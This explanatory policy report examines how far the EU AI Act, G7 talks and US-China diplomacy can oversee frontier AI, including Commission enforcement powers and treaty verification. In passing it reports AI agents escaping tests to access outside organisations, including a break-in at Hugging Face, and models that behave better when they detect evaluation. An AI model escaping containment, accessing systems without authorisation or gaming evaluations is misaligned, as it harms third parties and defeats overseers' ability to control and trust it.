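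Europe has some influence over the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML, which owns part of Mistral, is the world's largest supplier of the advanced machines that print chip circuits. Withholding those machines would be a poor way to slow AI, because the chips already in American data centres would keep running and Europe's own developers would find it harder to buy the chips they need to catch up.

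European customers, on whom Regnier's condition relies, are a more practical source of influence. Mensch says they pay American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year. He cites the sum as proof of dependence, though it covers much more than AI.

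## Does EU law already make AI companies prove that their models are safe?

The AI Act requires a company that offers one of the most capable models in the EU to test it, reduce the risks and be able to show the Commission that it has done so. The company does not have to prove that the model is safe or get permission to release it. The legal requirement is therefore weaker than Regnier's words suggest, but companies that want European customers also have a commercial reason to meet his condition that they prove their services safe.

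The part of the Act closest to Regnier's wording covers other products, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling such a product, its maker will have to show that it meets the law's requirements. Those rules did not yet apply when Regnier spoke, because the EU had postponed them seven weeks earlier.

### Which models the rules cover

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A model is on the market once its developer supplies it in the EU as part of a business, even for free, according to the definitions in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have duties under the Act, although they build their models in the United States.

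The stricter safety duties apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The legal definition, given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, covers risks specific to the most capable models. Such a risk must significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, and be able to spread widely through products that others build on the models. The Commission's examples, quoted in Fortune (2026), include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, and cyberattacks. They cover three of the four dangers that Amodei listed in June, but not automated research that accelerates the others.

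Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls into this category if tests show that it has "high impact capabilities". The Commission can also decide that a model is equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication).

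If 4,000 chips each carry out 500 trillion useful operations a second for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds, they perform about 1.04 × 10^25 operations in total, just over the threshold. Mistral trained Large 4 with roughly that many chips for roughly that long, so the same duties may apply to it as to the more capable American models, depending on how fast its chips ran. The European Commission has estimated that training a model of that size costs tens of millions of euros, far less than the leading companies now raise.

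The Act partly addresses European developers' worry about fixed thresholds, because Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. At the end of July 2026, the threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations used in training.

### What a provider has to do

A provider must notify the European Commission that its model belongs in the category, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The provider has also had four safety duties under *Article 55* of the Act since 2 August 2025.

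The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm, and the provider must document the results. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks from developing, selling or using the model. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and, as Constantin notes, protect both the model and the physical equipment it runs on against attack.

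The reporting duty covers only serious incidents, which the Act defines by their results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If the Hugging Face break-in did as little damage as Amodei says, OpenAI might not have had to report it on a strict reading of the Act, although a regulator would want to know about this kind of warning.

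A provider can show that it meets its duties by relying on an approved code of practice or on a European technical standard that covers them. If it does neither, *Article 55* requires it to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. This is the closest the rules for frontier models come to Regnier's "prove", but the company has to demonstrate that it has met its duties, not that its model is safe. It could test a model thoroughly, fix every problem it found and still release a model with a danger that the tests missed.

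The law could hardly demand more at present, because nobody knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe. If the law literally required proof, either every such model would be kept out of Europe or officials would end up accepting paperwork as proof.

### The Code of Practice and approval before release

The four duties are very general, so the Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to explain how a company can fulfil them. Independent experts drafted the code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only providers of models with systemic risk need the last chapter.

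Signing the code is voluntary. Tech Policy Press reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, while Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta signed none of it. Meta still has the same legal duties, but it has to persuade the Commission in another way that it fulfils them.

Under the code's safety chapter, a company writes down which systemic risks it will look for and how much risk it will accept. It sends the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on sale. Qualified outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company cannot find anyone suitable after searching. The code also requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches, which closes much of the gap in the Act's definition of an incident.

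None of these outsiders has to approve the release. The company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and sends the AI Office a report rather than an application for approval. This is very different from aircraft certification, which Amodei used as his example in June.

The Commission can evaluate a model, but no rule makes a company wait for an evaluation before launch, and the Act mostly does not apply to testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* overstates the Commission's role when it describes a power to demand evaluations "before regional release" and American companies facing pre-release review by two governments.

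The Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems, which are products used for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, credit decisions or the safety of machinery, to complete a "conformity assessment" before sale. It defines this as the process of demonstrating that the system meets the requirements. In many cases the company carries out the assessment itself. A frontier model is not a high-risk system just because it is powerful, but a product built on it can be.

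### What the Commission can do to a provider

For the first year after August 2025, the Commission could not enforce these duties with fines. The Next Web reports that the Commission had sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026 to share it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to require such access. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told the outlet that refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own", even if the company has broken no other rule.

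The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets officials ask for a model's source code and weights, and for access to the computers that host it. Officials can have every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and can make the company switch off logging that would reveal what they are doing.

The Commission may also appoint independent experts to do the work. When judging their independence, it has to consider any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research now have people working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, so some of the best-qualified evaluators may not be independent enough to examine those companies for the Commission.

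The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding.

In urgent cases, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. The implementing regulation lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight points to an infringement. This is the closest the rules come to a veto before release. But the Commission would have to find a problem and issue an order, whereas an approval system would keep every model off the market until someone had cleared it. Because the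 power comes from a procedural regulation that the Commission adopted itself, a company whose launch was blocked would probably go to court.

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land. The 3% limit therefore applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, and the €15 million limit to smaller ones. A company with a turnover of €40 billion, for example, could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

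Below that point, the smaller the company, the larger the maximum fine is relative to its turnover. For the company with €200 million, €15 million is 7.5% of a year's turnover. Most European model developers are much smaller than their American competitors, so they have more to fear from the fixed amount. The Commission can, however, set a fine much lower than the maximum.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The burden of proof is split, because a provider has to show how it meets its duties, but the Commission has to establish that the provider broke the rules in order to fine it. Regnier's sentence sounds as if the whole burden lay with the provider.

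The AI Office will also need enough people to use these powers. Before they took effect, Agence Europe reported that only 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

### Amodei's measures and the Act

The table compares Amodei's main proposals from June, September and November with EU law, to check Constantin's claim that the law already contained much of what Amodei wanted.

| Amodei's proposal | What EU law has | Result |
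|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks of each frontier model | Duty to evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | Already required for models on the EU market |
| Disclose serious incidents | Duty to report them to the AI Office | Already required, with a narrow definition |
| Outside evaluators working inside each company | Commission can send experts with employee-level access; the code calls for external evaluations | Partly required |
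| Common safety standards across companies | Voluntary Code of Practice | Partly required |
| Government power to block dangerous models | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU | Partly present |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next | Nothing | Absent |
| Limit on the rate of progress | Nothing | Absent |
| Permission for competitors to coordinate on safety | Nothing in the Act | Absent |

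Constantin is right about risk assessment and incident reports, but the comparison is less clear for evaluators. Amodei wants them on site all the time so that they notice when a company quietly drops a promise. The Commission's experts come only after an official decision, examine a particular model and then leave.

Amodei's evaluators may also publish their findings, subject to redactions in Anthropic's case. The Commission's experts must keep companies' secrets, so a competitor deciding whether to slow down would learn little from their visit. But a company cannot ask the Commission's experts to leave, whereas it can end a voluntary programme whenever it likes. Karpf's objection that invited evaluators are not backed by penalties does not apply to the Commission's experts.

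The EU's power to block models also differs in scope from the American power that Amodei outlined in November, which would cover training and internal use. If the Commission withdraws a model from the EU market, its developer can still use it outside the EU to build the next one.

### Whether the Act limits the pace of development

The Act does not limit how quickly a company may make its models more capable. Unlike the cap on computing power that Lifland favours, the threshold of 10^25 operations only determines which companies have extra duties. A company that crosses it may train a model ten times as large the following month, as long as it fulfils the same duties again.

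A regulator wanting to slow development under the existing rules might start with the Code of Practice. Signatories promise to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This resembles Amodei's November rule that a company must stop at certain capability thresholds until its safety measures catch up. If a company followed the code honestly and its safety research fell behind, it would have to slow down. But each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, and a company competing with others has a strong incentive to set that level high.

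The Commission might instead ask for a delay to reduce a risk it had found in an evaluation. It could argue that the term "mitigation measures" is broad enough to cover delaying the model it evaluated. An order not to train a successor would be much harder to justify, because that model does not yet exist and the company may never sell it in Europe.

The hardest case is a model used only inside the company, because that is where AI is used to improve AI. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the AI Act's duties can cover models used for internal processes that are essential for providing a product to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Models used for less important internal purposes can be exempt, but the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) points to a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the law, that does not extend this exemption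 to models with systemic risk.

On the Commission's reading, Anthropic might have duties for an unreleased model that its staff use to build the next Claude. A court probably would not go that far for a model used only in California, since the Act's definitions depend on supplying something in the EU. Even if it did, Anthropic would have to assess the risks of using the model that way, but would not have to wait the 14 days it has promised, let alone 60 to 90, before doing so.

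The European Commission says that on 9 October it called a special meeting of the Scientific Panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement. The panel's members include Judith Simon, who had accused AI companies of negligence in September. An alert from the panel could lead to an evaluation, but limiting the speed of AI development would take a new law.

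### What the digital omnibus changed

Regnier also said that the EU would not lower its standards. The Commission had proposed changes to the AI Act on 19 November 2025 as part of the "digital omnibus", a package to simplify digital rules (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). On 16 June 2026, Parliament adopted the position it had already agreed with the member states (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The changes took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin.

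Those duties will now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment. For high-risk AI built into products such as machinery, toys and lifts, they will start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*, from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, gives the new dates and adds that the reform relaxed several administrative requirements. Developers of AI that generates text or images also got four more months to mark the output so that machines can recognise it as AI-generated, if their systems were on the market before 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review.

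The omnibus made the law stricter in other places. It banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of any AI system built by the same provider as the general-purpose model inside it, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains. OpenAI, for example, will now deal only with the AI Office for both ChatGPT and its underlying model, instead of with national authorities as well.

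Constantin reports that the reform did not change the duties for models with systemic risk. Regnier's promise therefore holds for frontier models, the subject of Amodei's essay, but is harder to defend for high-risk systems. A recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that the delay should not reduce protection, and the requirements remain mostly intact. But a job applicant rejected by a faulty recruitment program in the spring of 2027 will not yet have the protection due under the original timetable. Vranken's complaint about deregulation has some merit for high-risk systems, but much less for the rules on frontier models.

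### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The summer's incidents were the first serious test of the Commission's new powers. They included OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations after it reached the internet during testing.

*EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026) reports Virkkunen as saying that the Commission left some developers out of its first information requests, in early September, because it was already in close contact with them. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have been among those developers. Both had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

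In two speeches in October, Virkkunen described the Commission's questions to AI developers without naming either company. The questions cover external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Amodei wants evaluators to ask similar questions, but a company that refuses to answer the Commission can face a fine.

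On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open that month or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. If they had, it would be easier to argue that the incidents concern Europe. Reuters reported the news the same evening, in a notice carried in Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026). The notice credits Bloomberg, so both reports rest on the same unnamed people.

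A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not mean the Commission had found that either company broke the law, and it must close them if it finds no grounds for a decision.

### Whether the research exemption covers the tests

Both incidents happened during testing, and several lawyers argued in October that the Act does not apply to testing. One of the two provisions that support them, Article 2(6), excludes models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", but companies that build models to sell them do not fit that description well.

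Article 2(8) gives the companies a much better defence. It excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the model goes on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, adds that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research or prototyping before they go on the market. If the agents ran on models that were not yet on the European market, the companies can say that they had no duty under the Act at the time.

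The same article makes an exception for testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase fits a company that decides to try out its product outside the laboratory, not an unplanned escape by its agents. The Act elsewhere describes a plan for such tests, with objectives and a duration. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that a company had knowingly given its agents internet access.

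Article 2(8) protects testing only before a model goes on the market, so it would not help a company whose agents ran on a model that Europeans were already using. This may settle part of the dispute, but the parties could still argue about whether an updated version counts as a new model.

People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 supports this reading, since it requires providers to assess risks that come from a model's development. The two provisions are compatible if the Commission examines what the company did when it later released the model, rather than the test itself. By then the company had to assess the model's risks, and it could hardly do so properly while ignoring an escape it had seen during development. This seems the Commission's most convincing argument, but it works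 only for models that later reach the European market.

On this reading, the Act would not cover a model that never goes on sale, however dangerous its tests were. A company could give its strongest agents their riskiest tasks before release, or never release them, and the Act would not require it to show anyone that it could contain them.

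## Can oversight work without the United States and China, and will they take part?

The German digital ministry said on 14 September that effective AI regulation would need both the United States and China, and that Berlin was already pressing the issue in the G7, 凤凰网 reported. The argument for including both is that the leading developers are there. By Epoch AI's count, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and the closest followers are Chinese. A rule that binds only one country leaves companies in the other free to continue. It may also shift work to the other country, because researchers go where the large experiments are and customers buy the better model.

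If only the leading side slows down, it can still delay frontier AI, but by the time the other side catches up, the delay equals the original lead. Suppose Chinese developers are seven months behind, which is Epoch AI's average, and keep their pace while the Americans drop to half speed. The gap then shrinks by half a month every month, and the Chinese draw level after 14 months. The Americans will have made seven months of progress in that time, so the frontier will be seven months behind where it would have been. If the Americans slow by only a quarter, the Chinese need 28 months to catch up, and the delay is again seven months.

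Amodei puts the American lead over China at six to twelve months at most and wants an extra year or two. Without China's participation, he could gain one year only if the lead is a full twelve months. This assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. Followers do learn from leaders, so the time gained would probably be somewhat longer, but two years looks out of reach.

The ministry named the United States and China together, but an agreement without China could still hold back the most capable models for some months, while one without the United States would hold back none of them. Berlin therefore has to persuade the US government, its ally, first, and the G7 is a reasonable place to start.

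### What the G7 did in 2026

The G7's digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May and agreed that AI systems must be secure against misuse, according to the UK government's *G7 nations agree first ever joint approach to protecting children online* (2026). Two weeks later, three days before the G7 leaders' summit opened in Evian, France, the American order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models. The order applied even to the company's own foreign employees, as Bertuzzi (2026) notes in *AI takes centre stage at G7*.

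On 17 June the leaders spent more than two hours at lunch with 11 chief executives, among them Amodei, Altman and Mistral's Arthur Mensch. According to Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026), nobody raised the cut-off directly, and those present shared a wish to keep China behind. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted better regulation to stop frontier models "falling into the hands of an authoritarian regime". He announced a platform on which democracies would define common standards.

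DPA reports in *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026) that the leaders did not agree on a joint declaration about AI. The G7 statement on economic growth contains one paragraph on frontier models, in which the leaders ask finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the opportunities and risks, and a group of cyber experts to share more information. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, also quotes a commitment to "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. None of these texts addresses the pace of AI development.

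At Evian, Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had a different priority from the one his digital ministry announced in September. He hoped for "intensive co-ordination with the American government" so that every country could use the technology, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). The leaders were discussing a scheme to give "trusted partners", either countries or companies, broader access to advanced models, partly to strengthen their cyber defences against China. Berlin thus wants Washington to grant access to the newest models and also to agree to common oversight of them, but asking for access leaves it in a weak position to insist on oversight.

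Karadeglija's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 22 September that he had talked to his G7 counterparts about setting up an international organisation for AI safety. After G7 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok in mid-October, Japan's finance minister said the G7 would hold tabletop exercises on the risks of AI in finance. In these exercises, officials talk through an invented emergency. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) adds that officials had set no date.

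The G7 digital ministers came closest to Amodei's concerns. They met online on 20 October, with Germany and the United States taking part, and France issued a chair's statement on the security of frontier AI. The fullest account is *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, by 春夏冬 (2026), the editor of a Japanese news site. The statement covers unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, as well as criminals and hostile states misusing models for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Ministers discussed what developers could do at every stage of a model's life, including before release. They also saw a need for members to share information about risks and incidents more uniformly.

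That is a wider scope than the research exemption in the EU's AI Act seems to allow, and an American representative was present for it. But the measures are described as steps developers "could" take, and cooperation with them is voluntary. The only new body under discussion is a high-level group to connect the four G7 groups that already deal with parts of the subject, in the digital, cybersecurity, finance and foreign-policy tracks. The ministers treated it as one of several options and did not decide to create it.

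For the rest, they want to use what exists, such as the work of international standards bodies and a reporting scheme under the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023 under Japan's presidency. Developers in the scheme publish their own answers about how they follow a code of conduct. 春夏冬 reports that the number of organisations answering rose from 19 in April 2025 to 31 in October 2026. Comparing self-written answers is useful to a regulator but would not reassure a competitor deciding whether to slow down.

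France described the risks of frontier AI as global by nature, and the ministers then stressed the G7's role in coordinating like-minded countries. Five countries outside the G7, including India and Brazil, joined the October meeting, but only for its other topic, protecting young people online. Bitter concludes that the G7 has built a framework that excludes China altogether and has left its claim to universal legitimacy unresolved.

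Berlin could answer that the G7 should agree on a common position first and approach China afterwards. That order makes sense if the members want China to join, but by Politico's account, leaders and chief executives at Evian united around China as a common enemy. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but the United States holds the presidency in 2026, and the American host of the G20 innovation ministers' meeting used the occasion to campaign against new AI rules.

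### Partners, customers and company pacts

Soares and Jahangir describe von der Leyen's plan to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on evaluation and verification. The plan does not require American or Chinese consent. These countries can agree on test methods, train inspectors and warn one another about problems they find in a model. They cannot slow the development of the most advanced AI, because the companies leading it are mainly subject to American law. Britain has slightly more influence than the others because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although DeepMind's parent company is American.

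The EU's AI Act also binds Chinese and American developers that supply models in Europe. But it does little about models that companies use only internally. It is also less effective for models with published weights, which is how many Chinese developers reach European customers. The Commission can order such a model off the market, but people can keep running copies they have already downloaded.

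An agreement among companies can cover training schedules and the internal use of unreleased models, which those two routes miss. It can also start sooner than a law. Its weakness is the difficulty of getting companies to join. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has argued against the need for a slowdown, no Chinese company has joined the American discussions, and American consumers are already suing because they suspect a pact exists.

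Europeans have another worry about leaving the matter to companies. Altman promoted an international forum for testing standards at the Evian lunch, and Victor Riparbelli, head of the British AI company Synthesia, thought standards were the most realistic thing to agree on. Mensch was warier, telling Politico that a good way to become "unassailable" abroad is to own the standards and enforce them. If he is right, Europeans have a reason to want governments involved even when the companies are willing to act by themselves.

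None of the three routes can restrain China's own training runs. Only the Chinese government can, and it is unlikely to while American companies are free to continue theirs.

### Washington's position

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, answered Amodei within a day. On Sunday 13 September he said that people should resist Congress "jumping in and imposing some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Two days later he told reporters that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China, with serious consequences for national security. But some House Democrats asked him to delay the coming recess until Congress had passed safeguards (CBS News, 2026, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*).

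Johnson's remarks on 15 September were less hostile to Amodei than the headlines suggest. He rejected a moratorium, which Amodei had not proposed, and said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should." Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI needs independent auditors and transparency from developers, which covers much of Amodei's first measure. Like the German ministry, he rejected a halt but said nothing against companies choosing to slow down.

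But he also said that the companies could regulate themselves, which raises the antitrust problem. If Congress wants companies to set the pace themselves, it would at least have to tell them what they may agree on.

Johnson opposes a moratorium mainly because China would gain from it, so an agreement that restrained China equally would remove that stated objection. He rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI, but expected President Trump and President Xi Jinping to discuss the subject at their coming meeting and to "make commitments to one another". A deal between the two governments therefore remains possible, though Europe would not be part of the talks.

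Trump shares Johnson's fear of losing to China, according to B.T.'s *Kongresleder afviser at bremse udvikling af AI* (2026). *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that in late September Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail. Prosecutors act after someone has broken a law, so they can do little about accidents that no law forbids or dangers nobody has yet encountered. The administration has since gone a little further by getting the companies to pledge outside evaluation in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but this also depends on the companies keeping their word.

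The June order against Anthropic also fits poorly with a policy of not intervening. It suggests that the administration objects more to standing rules than to intervention. Intervention without such rules may be worse for Europeans, because rules give some warning of what a government will do.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three major proposals before Congress on 4 December, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stricter state laws in force.

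The US proposals differ in how much they would require. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies obtain approval before releasing an advanced model, which is more than the EU requires. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions. It would also let the government demand limits on how fast capabilities grow.

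That last power is the closest any of these texts comes to what Amodei asked for in September, and EU law has nothing like it. But the draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it this month, those measures would not begin until June 2028, nine months after the end of the period in which Amodei fears a swarm of agents could seize the internet.

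An American law would not bind Chinese developers, but it could help persuade China to take part because it would give American negotiators something to offer. At present, the president could promise Xi a slower pace only by persuading private companies to slow down.

### Beijing's position and the September summit

Trump received Xi in Washington on 24 and 25 September, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay, for their second summit of the year. They agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) describes the meeting as launching a dialogue on AI between the two countries but leaving their technology competition unresolved.

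Accounts differ on how much was new. Mills quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments", and describes the outcome as an agreement to continue a dialogue and discuss how to notify each other of incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The most cautious reading, which fits all of these reports, is that the two governments agreed to talk but had not yet settled what they would tell each other.

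A notification channel would still be worth having. If an American company's AI agents escaped a test and broke into a Chinese bank's systems, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for an attack by the US government. A quick message could prevent that mistake. The two governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident, require their companies to report incidents quickly, and believe each other's messages. The channel would not make such escapes less likely.

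Mills reports that Xi publicly called for AI to remain "under human control". This does not amount to support for a slowdown, because a government can hold that view and still train models as fast as it can. But other governments can quote his words back to him when they ask what control requires.

Chinese official language became more specific on 3 November, when the country's economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to Ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). The announcement leaves open whether these standards would cover training and internal use, where the EU's Act is weakest, or would be rules on content and data presented as safety rules.

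An essay published the same month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, went much further. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that runaway AI self-improvement, or an "intelligence explosion", could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

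The Qiushi essay warns of AI that improves itself and agents that escape, the same two dangers Amodei raised at the start of his essay. Qiushi is a party journal, and its editors publish such warnings deliberately. This weakens the claim, common in Washington, that Chinese leaders would never take these risks seriously enough to negotiate about them. The essay is, however, neither a government decision nor an offer to negotiate.

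Governments that agree AI is dangerous may still disagree about what to do. China has the same reason as Mistral to distrust a slowdown proposed by the leading companies. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips while it talks to China, so China would be discussing restraint with a country that was deliberately holding back Chinese industry. Chinese negotiators would probably ask for relief from those controls in return for accepting limits. Amodei's plan offers none, which may be a bigger obstacle than any disagreement over safety.

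Each side also cites the other as a reason to keep developing AI. Johnson points to China, and Amodei himself argued in January that authoritarian countries would not stop if democracies did. A promise to slow down would not address either argument unless outsiders could check it.

### What inspectors would have to check

An agreement to slow frontier AI would raise at least four practical questions, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest: where the large computing clusters are, what they are being used for, whether a model has passed the tests the agreement requires, and what companies do with a finished model before they release it.

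Larger training runs are easier to detect from abroad. A run of 10^27 operations, a hundred times the EU's threshold, would take about 230 days on 100,000 chips that each carry out 500 trillion useful operations a second. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, the site draws 150 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellite images can show the buildings and power lines, and a foreign government can learn a good deal from electricity and customs records. A run at the EU's threshold needs about 4,000 of these chips for 60 days and only 6 megawatts, which many ordinary data centres could supply without attracting attention.

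A limit on very large runs is therefore much easier to police than a limit on moderate ones. But developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. If the computing power needed fell by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take about 10^26 in two years. The limit would have to be lowered as methods improved, and each reduction would bring it closer to the range where cheating is easy.

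*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, examines ten ways of detecting secret data centres or forbidden training runs. Some, such as satellite images and intelligence on energy use, need no cooperation from the suspected country. Others, such as inspections of data centres and chip factories, need its permission. A third group depends on hardware, such as chips that report their location. The paper also lists ways to evade each method, so an agreement would have to combine several.

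Even after a cluster is found, it is hard to tell from outside whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The chips would occasionally store a snapshot of the model they were working on. The developer would keep records of each training run, and an inspector could later check whether the snapshots matched the records. Governments would also have to track the supply of chips so that nobody could stockpile them secretly.

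The scheme is meant to protect secrets by letting inspectors confirm facts about a run without taking the model. It would still be hard for two rivals to accept. American companies design most advanced AI chips, and Beijing would suspect any monitoring feature in them of serving American spies. Washington would have the same doubts about Chinese equipment. Separate monitoring devices that both sides had designed and inspected together might be easier to accept than features inside the chips.

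Mauricio Baker and colleagues consider both kinds of device in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), along with methods that rely on people, such as protecting whistleblowers. They conclude that states could eventually check compliance through six largely independent approaches, so that the system could still work if one failed. However, much of the technology did not yet exist or had not faced serious attempts to defeat it.

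To rely on an evaluation, inspectors must know that the model they tested is the one the company uses. They can confirm this with a digital fingerprint of the weights if they can also check the running system. Even then, the result may mislead them, because some models behave better when they detect that they are being tested. Governments that disagree about which answers are dangerous could at least share tests for cyberattacks or for attempts to escape control, since neither side gains if a dangerous model passes those tests.

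The waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would be the hardest rule to verify between rivals. A company could break it by having staff quietly use the new model for research on existing computers, with no new building or unusual electricity use, so inspectors would need to see inside the company's daily work. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence when METR, an evaluator it had invited, reported on this subject. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to give the other's inspectors more than Anthropic allowed METR to publish.

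So a treaty on the pace of AI could not yet be checked reliably, but a cruder agreement might be. The two governments could declare their largest computing clusters, report escapes to each other and cap the largest training runs, with each monitoring the other mainly by its own means. This would miss smaller runs and everything companies do with finished models, but it would limit the most expensive advances, and both countries could check parts of it without admitting foreign inspectors.

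Germany has no vote in such a bargain, but it can work on the missing tools before a bargain is reached. Its new AI safety institute and the Canadian and British partners von der Leyen named could build monitoring devices and let outsiders try to defeat them in European data centres. The supercomputer JUPITER is large enough for a realistic trial.
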